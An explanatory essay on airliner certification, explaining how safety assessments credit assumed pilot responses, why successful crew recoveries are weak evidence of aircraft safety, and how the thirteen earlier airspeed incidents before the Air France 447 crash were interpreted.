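# What pilot recoveries prove about the safety of automated aircraft, and what they do not

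## What does an airliner's safety assessment expect its pilots to do?

Modern airliners fly most of each trip under automatic control, while two pilots watch the automation and take over if it fails or does something unexpected. When people bring a flight to a safe end after such a fault or surprise, the event is called a recovery, or a save. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes a recovery in Indonesia in October 2018. Soon after take-off, a false sensor reading caused an automatic system on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain eventually cut off the electric motor that was doing this, and the crew used the manual control for the rest of the flight. On its next flight, with a different crew, the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing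 all 189 people on board. The first crew's recovery had not shown that the aircraft was safe.

Pilots are there to deal with faults, so a successful recovery may be some evidence that the aircraft is safe. How much it shows depends on what the manufacturer and the regulator expected pilots to do, which they set out in the safety assessment long before any crew meets the fault.

### What the automation does and what it leaves to the crew

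The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the European design rules for large aircraft, with guidance on how to meet them. In EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, automation means a task that the aircraft's systems carry out by themselves, "started by a high-level control action of the flight crew". For example, the pilot chooses an altitude or a route, and the systems work out the necessary control movements.

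Several systems share this work. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold a height, a heading or a rate of climb, or to follow a programmed path. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, usually to keep a chosen speed. The flight management computer stores the route, calculates efficient speeds and descent points, and sends targets to the other two. Each system controls something slightly different in each of its modes, so pilots have to know which mode is active to predict what the aircraft will do next.

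Many newer types also have fly-by-wire controls. The pilot's stick or control column sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces; there is no direct mechanical link. In most of these designs, the computers also limit or resist commands that would stall the aircraft, roll it too far or take it past its maximum speed. These protections depend on working sensors and computers, and certain failures disable some or all of them.

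The automation also handles many emergencies. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Top-Level Automation*, reported two examples from a pilots' union forum. Mike Carriker, Boeing's chief pilot for new aircraft, said that if a Boeing 787 loses both engines, the autopilot stays on, powered by a small turbine that drops into the airstream, while the aircraft's systems attempt to restart the engines. Terry Lutz, an Airbus test pilot, described an engine failure during take-off at maximum weight in which the aircraft automatically keeps its wings level and holds its heading.

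The pilots' job is to monitor whether the aircraft is doing what they asked of it. If it isn't, they have to work out why, often from several alerts at once, and then disconnect whatever is at fault, fly by hand if necessary and work through the right checklist. Dave McKenney, a United Airlines captain who chaired the discussion that Rosenkrans reported, said that when an automated system fails, the industry has relied on the pilots "to intercede and resolve the issues".

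### How certification grades a failure

Before an airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must show the regulator that the aircraft can tolerate failures in its own systems. The central rule is numbered 25.1309 in both the US and Europe, and *System Safety Assessments* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), brought the US wording closer to Europe's. Under this rule, the worse the consequence of a failure, the rarer it has to be.

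The work begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers consider each function of the aircraft (such as showing the airspeed, slowing down on the runway, or keeping the cabin pressurized) and ask what would happen if it stopped or worked incorrectly in each phase of flight. They do this before the details of the design exist, because the answers determine how they will have to build the system. They call each bad outcome a "failure condition" and assign it a hazard class. The classes below follow the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on the rule. EASA uses the same classes.

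| Hazard class | Aircraft and passengers | Pilots | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours (for reference; the manufacturer need not prove it) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins; distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or conditions that make the work harder | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
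| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too much work or distress for anyone to rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in a billion flight hours |

The frequencies are averages over all the flying that all aircraft of a type will ever do. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year flies three million hours annually. In that fleet, a major failure condition at its frequency limit would occur about 30 times a year, a hazardous one about once every three years, and a catastrophic one about once every three centuries.

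The figure of one in a billion is partly arbitrary. EASA explains that historically there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and that the aircraft's systems accounted for roughly a tenth of these. The rule-makers wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a target of one serious accident per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. To divide this among individual failure conditions, they assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic ones, which gives each a limit of one in a billion. The FAA traces the scheme to British work on Concorde in the 1960s and has kept the numbers since because it considers the safety achieved with them acceptable. The starting figure was a rate of accidents, so it left out faults that crews had caught in time.

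A catastrophic failure condition also must not result from any single failure, however unlikely that failure is. The designer has to assume that any one part can break on any flight, and therefore has to provide duplication, such as a second sensor, a second computer, or a separate channel that can overrule the first.

The class also affects how much proof the FAA expects. For a hazardous or catastrophic condition, it normally expects a detailed safety analysis, usually with calculated probabilities. For a major condition, if the system is similar to equipment already flying on other aircraft, the FAA will usually accept an engineering appraisal and a satisfactory service history. Because that history can include faults that pilots caught, the way those faults are counted matters even at this stage.

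### How an assumed crew response changes the class

An assumed crew response is what the engineers assessing an airliner's safety expect its pilots to notice and do, and how fast. The engineers use it when they decide how bad a failure would be. The FAA tells them to consider anything that would make the outcome worse or better, and one of its two examples of a mitigating factor is the crew's ability to recognise the failure and act on it.

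The engineers then identify the action that would contain the failure. They check that the aircraft will give the pilots a sign of the trouble, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the action correctly and in time. To do this, they consult pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists, and in complicated cases they test the failure in a simulator or in flight. If all these conditions are met, the engineers classify the failure by the effects that remain after the pilots have acted. This milder classification determines the reliability target, the need for duplication and the depth of the analysis. The action goes into the flight manual as a procedure.

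An invented example shows how much can depend on what the assessment expects pilots to do. Suppose a manufacturer adds a function that reduces the load on the wings in rough air. When a sensor detects a strong gust, the function briefly raises the spoilers, hinged panels on top of the wing that reduce lift. Now suppose the sensor sticks at a high reading just after take-off, when the aircraft is heavy, slow and close to the ground. The function raises the spoilers fully and holds them there.

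If the engineers assume that nobody reacts, the aircraft sinks and crashes, so the failure condition is catastrophic. The manufacturer must show that it will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a single stuck sensor must not be able to cause it. One remedy is to fit two sensors and raise the panels only if both detect a gust. If each sensor gives this false reading once in 200,000 hours, both will do so within the same hour about once in 40 billion hours, provided that nothing, such as ice, can affect both at once. The computer that reads the sensors will need similar safeguards.

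Alternatively, the engineers assume that a warning sounds and a pilot presses a switch to turn the function off. The panels drop and the climb resumes. The failure then causes only a brief loss of height and a few busy moments for the crew, which fits the description of a major failure condition. The limit for such a condition is one in 100,000 hours, and the ban on single failures no longer applies. One sensor that misreads once in 200,000 hours meets that limit, so the manufacturer can leave out the second sensor.

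The fault and its effect on the wing are the same in both versions. In the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, the two-sensor design would produce the event about once in 13,000 years. The one-sensor design would produce it about 15 times a year, and each time a crew would have to save the flight. Whether this is acceptable depends on the crew failure probability, the chance that a crew does not recover after the fault occurs. If one crew in 100 failed, there would be a crash about every seven years. Limiting crashes from this cause to one in a billion hours would require crews to fail no more than once in 5,000 attempts.

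The manufacturer does not have to show that pilots would meet such a figure. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify crew error. If pilots can recognise the signs of a failure and the required action does not overload them, the manufacturer may assume in its analysis that they take it, which sets the probability of crew failure to zero in the calculation.

The manufacturer must demonstrate how reliable the warning is, but not how reliably the pilot responds to it. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning to the crew, the FAA requires the combination of that failure and a failed warning to be as rare as any other catastrophic event. In the spoiler example, the manufacturer would have to show that the warning is out of action no more than once in 5,000 times.

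The guidance does limit this kind of reasoning. The pilots' action must not require exceptional skill or strength. The FAA writes that crew action "should not be used in lieu of appropriate system design", and it asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the pilots act late or not at all. If the result would be severe, the warning may have to meet stricter requirements, and the pilots' response may be examined more closely. A careful reviewer might well refuse to give the spoiler function the milder classification, because a crew has so little time just after take-off. But refusal, like approval, would rest on a judgement about people. Even the line between "major" and "hazardous" in the table is partly such a judgement, because it depends on whether the crew can still be relied on.

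### Why regulators allow it

It is hard to see how anyone could certify an airliner if its safety assessment gave pilots no credit. Parts wear out, sensors ice over, lightning strikes, and every added defence brings new parts that can fail, so the assessment assumes that things will break. The FAA lists eleven techniques for containing the consequences, including backup systems, physical separation, safety margins, crew warnings and crew procedures, and adds that one technique alone is seldom adequate. If the assessment ignored the pilot, even an engine failure on take-off could count as catastrophic on an aircraft without automatic help, because somebody has to keep the aircraft straight.

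There is also no obvious machine to take the pilots' place. At the forum in 2012 someone raised the idea of a "big red button" that would recover an airliner from any upset. Lutz liked the idea but, Rosenkrans reports, thought it would be "very, very difficult" to make the button work in the situations where one would want it, and then in all the fringe cases.

Trained crews handle most of the failures they meet. A dead generator, a hydraulic leak or an engine shutdown usually ends with a checklist and a landing. EASA credits crews with a positive contribution to safety because they can assess a changing situation, weigh the possible actions and choose one. It also notes that healthy, alert and well-trained pilots make errors, and that flight deck design influences some of them. EASA says that designs known to invite errors were accepted in the past because training or procedures were supposed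 to make up for them, reasoning it now considers often inappropriate. Its rules therefore require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene.

The evidence behind these assumptions is weak. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors in operating a particular design. The NTSB revisited the problem in 2019, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, whose pilots Boeing had assumed would respond promptly and correctly. It thought that better methods probably existed by then, but that manufacturers did not commonly use them and regulators did not require them. EASA has since made a similar complaint in a proposal reported by FlightGlobal. It wrote that whether the crew's action has the expected effect "directly affects the classification", and that most manufacturers do no systematic work to show that their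 assumptions about crews are valid. EASA has also issued guidance on analysing events in service in which people intervened. Those events are often the only test of an assumed crew response, apart from expert opinion and some hours in a simulator.

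## What does a successful recovery prove, and what does it leave unproved?

A crew that saves a flight has passed that test, so it seems natural to count the event in the aircraft's favour. The argument against doing so runs like this:

1. A recovery can happen only after something has gone wrong, so every recovery is also a report of a fault.
2. The crew's success does not remove the design weakness. It stays until somebody changes the aircraft, its displays or its procedures.
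3. Sooner or later another crew will meet the same fault, and that crew may not cope.
4. So a recovery is weak evidence that the aircraft is safe, and people who take it for strong evidence will probably leave the weakness alone.

A successful recovery leaves the underlying weakness in place, almost by definition. Other conclusions are less certain. Engineers expect some faults, so an expected fault doesn't mean the design is bad. The danger to the next crew depends on how often crews fail to recover, and a successful recovery gives some information about that. Researchers have run experiments on whether people find recoveries more reassuring than they should.

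### Accidents as a product of three numbers

For any one kind of fault, the expected number of accidents is:

**accidents = flights × fault rate × crew failure probability**

The fault rate is the share of flights on which the fault occurs.

Suppose a fleet makes 30 million flights and the fault occurs on 1 in 100,000 of them, or 300 flights. If crews fail to recover 1 time in 100, there will be 297 recoveries and 3 crashes. If they fail 1 time in 10, the same aircraft with the same fault will have 270 recoveries and 30 crashes.

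A short record may not show whether crews fail to recover from the fault 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 10. In the first million flights, crews will meet the fault about ten times. The chance that they save all ten flights is 90% at the lower failure rate and still 35% at the higher one. If the two rates seemed equally likely at the start, ten saves and no crashes would still leave a 28% chance that the higher rate is true and that crashes will be ten times as frequent as at the lower rate.

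A successful recovery is evidence about only the third number in the formula. It cannot make the fault rarer. The fault that preceded it is evidence about the fault rate, and often suggests that the aircraft is less safe.

### The fault as evidence against the design

If a major failure condition occurs no more often than certification allows and crews handle it, the aircraft is performing as its engineers predicted. A fault counts against the design when it occurs more often than they predicted, when it does more harm than its hazard class allows, or when they did not foresee it.

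In those cases, the fault can be stronger evidence against the aircraft's safety than the recovery is for it. Suppose a manufacturer predicts that a certain fault will occur on 1 flight in 10 million. An outside engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that this is right and a 10% chance that the true rate is 1 in 100,000. She also thinks it equally likely that crews would fail to handle the fault 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 10. After only 100,000 flights, a crew meets the fault for the first time and lands safely.

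A first fault at that point is about 37 times as likely at the higher rate as at the predicted one, so her probability for the higher rate should rise from 10% to about 80%. The recovery should also make her slightly more confident in crews, moving her odds in favour of the lower failure probability from 50:50 to about 52:48. When she multiplies the two factors, her estimate of the crash rate rises about sevenfold, from about 1 in 17 million flights to about 1 in 2.3 million, even though the flight ended safely.

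If she had known the exact fault rate beforehand, she would have learned nothing from the fault, and the recovery would have lowered her estimate by about 4%. How a recovery affects confidence in the aircraft therefore depends mostly on how surprising the fault was.

### How many saves would be enough?

Suppose that each crew that meets the fault fails with probability *p*, regardless of how other crews fared. The chance that *n* crews in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean run is unlikely. By convention, statisticians ask how large *p* could be before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

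***p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

After one save, the 95% confidence upper bound on the probability that a crew fails is 95%, which rules out little except that crews nearly always fail. After thirteen saves, the number of earlier airspeed failures that investigators studied after an Air France Airbus crashed in 2009, the bound is about 21%. Even if a fifth of crews would fail, thirteen successes in a row would still happen about 1 time in 20, so the bound is not an estimate of how many crews would fail. Lowering it to 1 in 100, the failure probability that the FAA used for 737 MAX crews after the Lion Air crash, takes about 299 saves without a loss. For runs longer than about thirty, dividing three by the number of saves gives nearly the same bound.

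The hypothetical spoiler function described earlier was safe enough only if crews failed in no more than one of every 5,000 recovery attempts. Supporting that figure would take about 15,000 consecutive recoveries. At 15 faults a year, the fleet would take a thousand years to accumulate that many.

Bayesian statistics gives a best estimate as well as a bound. It starts with a prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence, and updates it using what happened. Under a uniform prior, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* saves and no losses, the estimated chance that the next crew fails is then 1/(*n* + 2). After thirteen saves that is 1 in 15, or 6.7%, and the 95% upper limit is about 19%, close to the 21% from the other method.

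The uniform prior poorly describes what anyone believes about airline pilots, since it implies that half of all crews would fail at the first attempt. An engineer who has watched many crews handle the fault in a simulator might start with a failure rate of 1 in 100. If she is about as confident in that figure as someone who began with the uniform prior and then saw 98 saves, her estimate after *n* more saves is 1/(*n* + 100).

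| Saves in a row, no loss | 95% upper bound on crew failure probability | Estimate from a uniform prior | Estimate from a prior of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 33% | 0.99% |
| 13 | 21% | 6.7% | 0.88% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0.25% |

A recovery should raise confidence in crews, and the last two columns give some idea of how much. Someone who knew nothing about crews should learn a good deal from the first recovery, but someone who already trusted them to succeed 99 times in 100 should hardly change her mind. If the first crew to meet the fault had crashed instead, her estimate of the failure rate would have roughly doubled, to 2%, which is about a hundred times the change a recovery would cause.

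These sums count every recovery as one save in the table, however the crew achieved it. Investigators can learn more by finding out how the crew recovered. A crew that recognised the fault in five seconds and lost no height is better evidence for the assumed response than one that tried three wrong remedies and recovered just above the ground.

### Why experience cannot show very low failure rates

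Software engineers faced the same statistical problem when computers took over flight controls, because regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a figure by testing. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few to measure a rate with any precision.

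Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If a program has run for some number of hours without failing, and the person judging it began with no opinion about its reliability, there is an even chance that it will run for the same number of hours again before its first failure. For this person to have even odds on a billion hours, the program must already have run for a billion without failing. They also found that someone who wants even odds on a million hours after a test of only a thousand essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

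Neither paper is about pilots, but the same calculations apply to any kind of failure. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example flies three million hours a year. Ten years without a particular event would support a rate of about 1 in 10 million hours, the limit for a hazardous failure condition. Supporting the limit for a catastrophic condition would take a thousand years without the event. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability by testing.

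Confidence in anything rarer has to come from knowledge of the design. Littlewood and Strigini mention generous safety margins, simplicity and small changes from designs that people already trust, though they warn that these help less with software than with other engineering. For a crew's response, the equivalents might be a clear warning, an easy action and plenty of time to take it, all of which engineers can examine before the first fault occurs.

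The same paper also reports that testing removes the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A mature aircraft may likewise contain weaknesses that have produced one recovery each, or none. The paper also reports that a repair can introduce a new fault. If a manufacturer rewrites the software after a recovery, flights made with the old version no longer count in full as evidence for the new one.

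### Where the simple sum goes wrong

The bound and the estimates assume a complete list of events and crews that are interchangeable. Airlines have neither.

**Unreported saves.** A crash becomes public, but a crew that deals with a brief fault may never report it. Suppose crews report only one save in five. In the example with 297 saves and 3 crashes, the record would then show about 59 saves and 3 crashes. Crews would look worse than they are, appearing to fail about 5% of the time instead of 1%. The aircraft would look better than it is, because the fault would appear to occur once in 480,000 flights instead of once in 100,000. Until the first crash, the record may not show the fault at all.

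**Unequal crews.** Suppose nine crews in ten always handle a certain fault, and the tenth fails half the time. A crew chosen at random then has a 5% chance of failing. If it succeeds, it is more likely to be one of the strong crews, so its chance of failing next time drops to 2.6%. But the recovery is mostly evidence about that crew. Every other crew's chance of failing is still 5%, and the next fault will almost certainly happen to one of them.

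Airlines also differ. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, because the two use it differently. If a manufacturer sells a new aircraft type first to airlines with experienced crews and later to airlines with many new pilots, the early recoveries are a poor guide to the later flights.

A successful recovery may depend partly on luck in when the fault occurs. A crew may have several minutes to deal with a fault at cruising height on a clear day, but only seconds just after take-off. If one fault in ten occurs near the ground, there is about a one-in-four chance that a run of thirteen faults will include none of these. Thirteen recoveries from such a run provide no direct evidence about whether crews can recover from faults near the ground.

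The most serious error comes from conditions that make both the fault and a crew failure likely. A storm at night, for example, can ice up a sensor while the pilots are busy avoiding the worst of the weather. Suppose 1% of the 30 million flights meet such a storm, and half of the 300 faults occur on those flights. Crews fail to recover from 1 fault in 100 in ordinary conditions and 1 in 5 in the storm. The faults would then cause 1.5 crashes in ordinary conditions and 30 in storms.

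An analyst who measured crew performance across a normal mix of flights would see few storms. She would estimate the crew failure probability at 1.2% and predict between three and four crashes, but the true total is over thirty. The three-factor formula still holds if its last factor is the failure probability in the conditions where the fault occurs, rather than in average conditions.

Designers had hoped to make flight computers safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, expecting that the versions would seldom fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions made the same mistakes together far more often than independent programs would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another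 probably will too. Crews may also find the same situations hard, since they learn from similar manuals and practise in similar simulators. If so, a situation that defeats one well-trained crew is more likely than average to defeat another.

Shared failures can also go undetected for a long time. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, the system would be about a thousand times less reliable than its designers thought, and a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure.

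### How people read a near miss

This matters because engineers, airlines and regulators may not naturally treat a recovery as a warning. In experiments, people mostly treat one as reassurance.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and differently after the failure. In a second set of studies, people who had information about a near miss chose a riskier course than people without it.

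Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people made those choices because they had lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering it slightly would be defensible on Bayesian grounds, since a danger that passes without harm may be smaller than it looked. But they concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate, so someone could quote the same odds as before and still act as if the odds had improved.

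The same researchers found similar behaviour with natural disasters. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants had to respond to an approaching hurricane. Those who read about an earlier near miss that had done no damage were less likely to take precautions than those who read nothing about the past or read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss had made them more optimistic but had not changed their general willingness to take risks. Expertise seems to give little protection against this effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports on related studies in which professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions after near misses.

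Evidence from outside this group supports the same conclusion. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* reports two experiments, with 51 and 104 people, in which players rated themselves as luckier when a wheel of fortune stopped close to a heavy penalty. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more willing to let their insurance lapse.

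Some evidence points the other way. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland, 106 of whom had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Depending on the hazard, between 78% and 91% of them reported higher perceived risk. A survey cannot show that the close calls caused the worry, because students on dangerous farms would have more of both. But a close call on a farm is vivid and personal, unlike a paragraph about a past hurricane.

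How people interpret an escape seems to strongly affect how they judge later danger. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, describes these researchers' distinction between "resilient" near misses, in which good work prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, in which only luck did. These are mainly two interpretations, and the same event can often support either.

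People may see a pilot's recovery as a sign of resilience, with better reason than when a hurricane happens to turn away, because the crew's skill was real. Some extra confidence in crews is reasonable, but extending it to the aircraft is a mistake. These experiments used stories and games, and none of them tested whether airline engineers make that mistake about a fault in their own design.

A good outcome can also make people judge the decision behind it more favorably. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases,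 ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. Over the paper's five studies, the participants who were asked thought they should ignore outcomes, but they did not manage to.

Only twenty students took part, and each saw both versions of a case, so some simply repeated their earlier rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery part online with 692 people and showed each person only one version. The effect was larger, with success raising the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a big difference by the norms of psychology. Even people who said outcomes should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher when the patient lived.

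The choice to fit one sensor and rely on the crew is the same kind of decision. It is equally wise or foolish whether the first crew to meet the fault saves the flight or crashes, but if people judge engineers as they judge physicians, they will think it wiser after a save. Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can be fair evidence when the person judging a decision does not know what the decision-maker knew. A regulator who has never seen the manufacturer's simulator results can therefore reasonably learn something from how real crews fare, but she has less excuse for judging the choice by a single landing if she has both the results and the design.

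When a fault keeps recurring without disaster, people may stop seeing it as a fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, but each shuttle had returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Something similar happened before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam debris had struck shuttles on earlier missions, and according to Design World, near-miss reporting at NASA was low in the period before Columbia's launch.

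Organisations can partly counter this. In three studies, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers found that suitable prompts led students and NASA staff to judge near misses more critically (*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, 2014).

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined whether US airlines learn from events that stop short of an accident. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), they found that airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but made changes after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk. Peter Madsen told the newspaper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world, but that the ones they consider benign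 "might be slipping through the cracks". Those could easily include faults that a good crew handles smoothly.

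## Have crews recovered from faults that later caused crashes?

Several times before the Lion Air recovery of October 2018, other crews had also coped with a fault that later destroyed an aircraft of the same type. In most of these cases, somebody had noticed the earlier events, studied them and started to correct the fault. Air France flight 447 is the best documented case.

### Thirteen safe flights before Air France 447

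On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the BEA, the French air accident investigator, traces the crash to a fault that lasted about a minute. An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's three probes, and the speeds calculated from them stopped agreeing. The autopilot and autothrust (Airbus's name for the autothrottle) disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

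The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed above 37,500 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. In a BEA simulation in which the co-pilot did not touch the controls, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and height changed very little.

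Airbus's procedure for this failure began with memory items, emergency actions that pilots must carry out before they read a checklist. The pilots were to switch off the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight directors (bars on the display that show which way to steer). They were then to set a nose angle and a thrust that would keep the aircraft flying safely whatever the speed display showed. After that they could look up more exact settings in a handbook.

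The investigators found 13 earlier cases for which they could obtain both crew reports and recorded data. All occurred in cruise on A330s or closely related A340s, flown by five airlines. The autopilot disconnected on all 13 flights, the stall warning sounded on nine, and the longest continuous loss of valid speed readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds. Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews stayed within about a thousand feet of their altitude. All of them later got the autopilot back.

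All 13 crews kept their aircraft safe, but the BEA found no sign that any of them had carried out the memory items or the rest of the procedure. None seems to have switched off the flight directors, adjusted the thrust promptly or aimed for the prescribed nose angle of five degrees. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and two of those thought the sensors measuring the angle of the airflow disagreed. On two flights, the crew re-engaged an autopilot when two of the speed readings agreed with each other but were both wrong.

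These crews survived because the failure was short and an A330 in steady cruise needs little pilot input. Most kept the nose where it was or descended to gain some margin. The 13 flights were fair evidence that pilots who did roughly that would be safe. But the safety assessment relied on pilots diagnosing the failure and following the procedure, and the flights were poor evidence that they would.

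One further flight came closer to disaster. In November 2003, the crew of an A330 from the Brazilian airline TAM lost their speed readings at 36,000 feet and made large control inputs, sometimes with both pilots acting at once. The nose rose to 13 degrees above the horizon. For four minutes, those on board were alternately pressed into their seats at nearly twice their weight and lifted out of them. The aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet, so this flight would have looked mild in a check for large height deviations. It is not among the 13 because the investigators had no crew report.

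Pilots may also have learned from the earlier flights to distrust the stall warning. In thin air at high altitude, turbulence can set it off briefly once the normal protections are lost, and many of the crews who heard it thought it didn't match what the aircraft was doing. The BEA concluded that other crews might well ignore a first, short warning, as the crew of flight 447 did. In November 2008 Air France sent its pilots a note about the speed failures. It described crews who had felt no approach to a stall "despite the activation of the stall warning", and it did not repeat the procedure. The note accurately summarized six safe flights, but a pilot could easily have read it as a reason not to worry about the warning.

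### What Air France, Airbus and the regulator made of the saves

Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France pilots filed nine safety reports of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s, and the airline discussed them at weekly safety meetings. Seven of the reports mentioned the stall warning. Two of the captains added that such a failure could destabilise a crew, because the pilots had to work out what was going on. A safety officer interviewed most of the pilots, and their accounts did not suggest an immediate risk. The airline also examined some of the recorded data to check that no crew had lost control of the flight path. In autumn 2008 it judged that the failures did not immediately affect safety, though it never fully documented that assessment.

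After the crash, Air France searched its flight data again and found six more incidents that no safety report had mentioned. The airline could therefore have learned from at least 15 incidents, of which it had known about nine.

Air France's operations staff asked Airbus about the procedure in September 2008. Airbus answered that pilots should follow it but needed the memory items only when safety was at risk, which was not the case in cruise. That answer makes the behaviour of the 13 crews easier to excuse, but it doesn't explain why none of them went on to the rest of the procedure, which applied whether or not they had used the memory items. Air France had also added an unreliable-airspeed exercise to its simulator training, and all three pilots of flight 447 had done it within the previous 15 months. The exercise was set just after take-off, with no alarms, and other Air France pilots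 said it had not surprised them much. Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure at high altitude.

Most of the effort went into the probes. In September 2007 Airbus had recommended a newer model of the Thales probe in a service bulletin, which airlines can choose whether to follow unless a regulator makes it compulsory. Air France had seen no such trouble on its long-haul fleet, so it chose to fit the new model only when an old one failed. When the incidents began, it asked Airbus whether the newer probe would help. Airbus thought this unlikely, because Thales had developed it to cope with heavy rain, not ice crystals. In November 2008 Air France suggested switching to another manufacturer's probes.

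In February 2009 Thales tested both of its probe models in more severe icing than the specifications required, and the newer one did better. Airbus told Air France about the results in April and offered it a trial of the newer model. The airline decided instead to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s, and on 19 May it ended its monitoring of the problem. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash, but the aircraft that flew from Rio still had the old probes.

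The fault's hazard class explains why no regulator had required the change. Airbus classed a sudden drop in several indicated speeds as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic. According to the BEA, this classification depended on there being training in the procedure. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents in cruise that appeared to involve blocked probes. Airbus analysed each one, concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and kept the classification at major. Events in that class did not have to be reported to the European regulator, EASA.

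This arrangement was close to circular. The failure was rated only as major because crews were supposed to handle it in a certain way. That rating meant the regulator did not automatically see the events that could have shown whether they did. After taking over the A330 files in November 2005, EASA heard of no further cases on Airbus's long-range aircraft until September 2008. It learned of them because the head of a small airline, Air Caraïbes, had written to the French authorities about two incidents and said he was replacing all his probes.

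EASA put the matter on the agenda of its meeting with Airbus that December. Airbus presented 17 cases since 2003, nine of them from 2008, and could not explain the increase. It argued that the recent events had revealed nothing new and that the fleet remained airworthy. EASA asked for a yearly review of the trend, but on 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, it wrote to the French authorities that the failure was still classed as major and that the probe change need not be compulsory.

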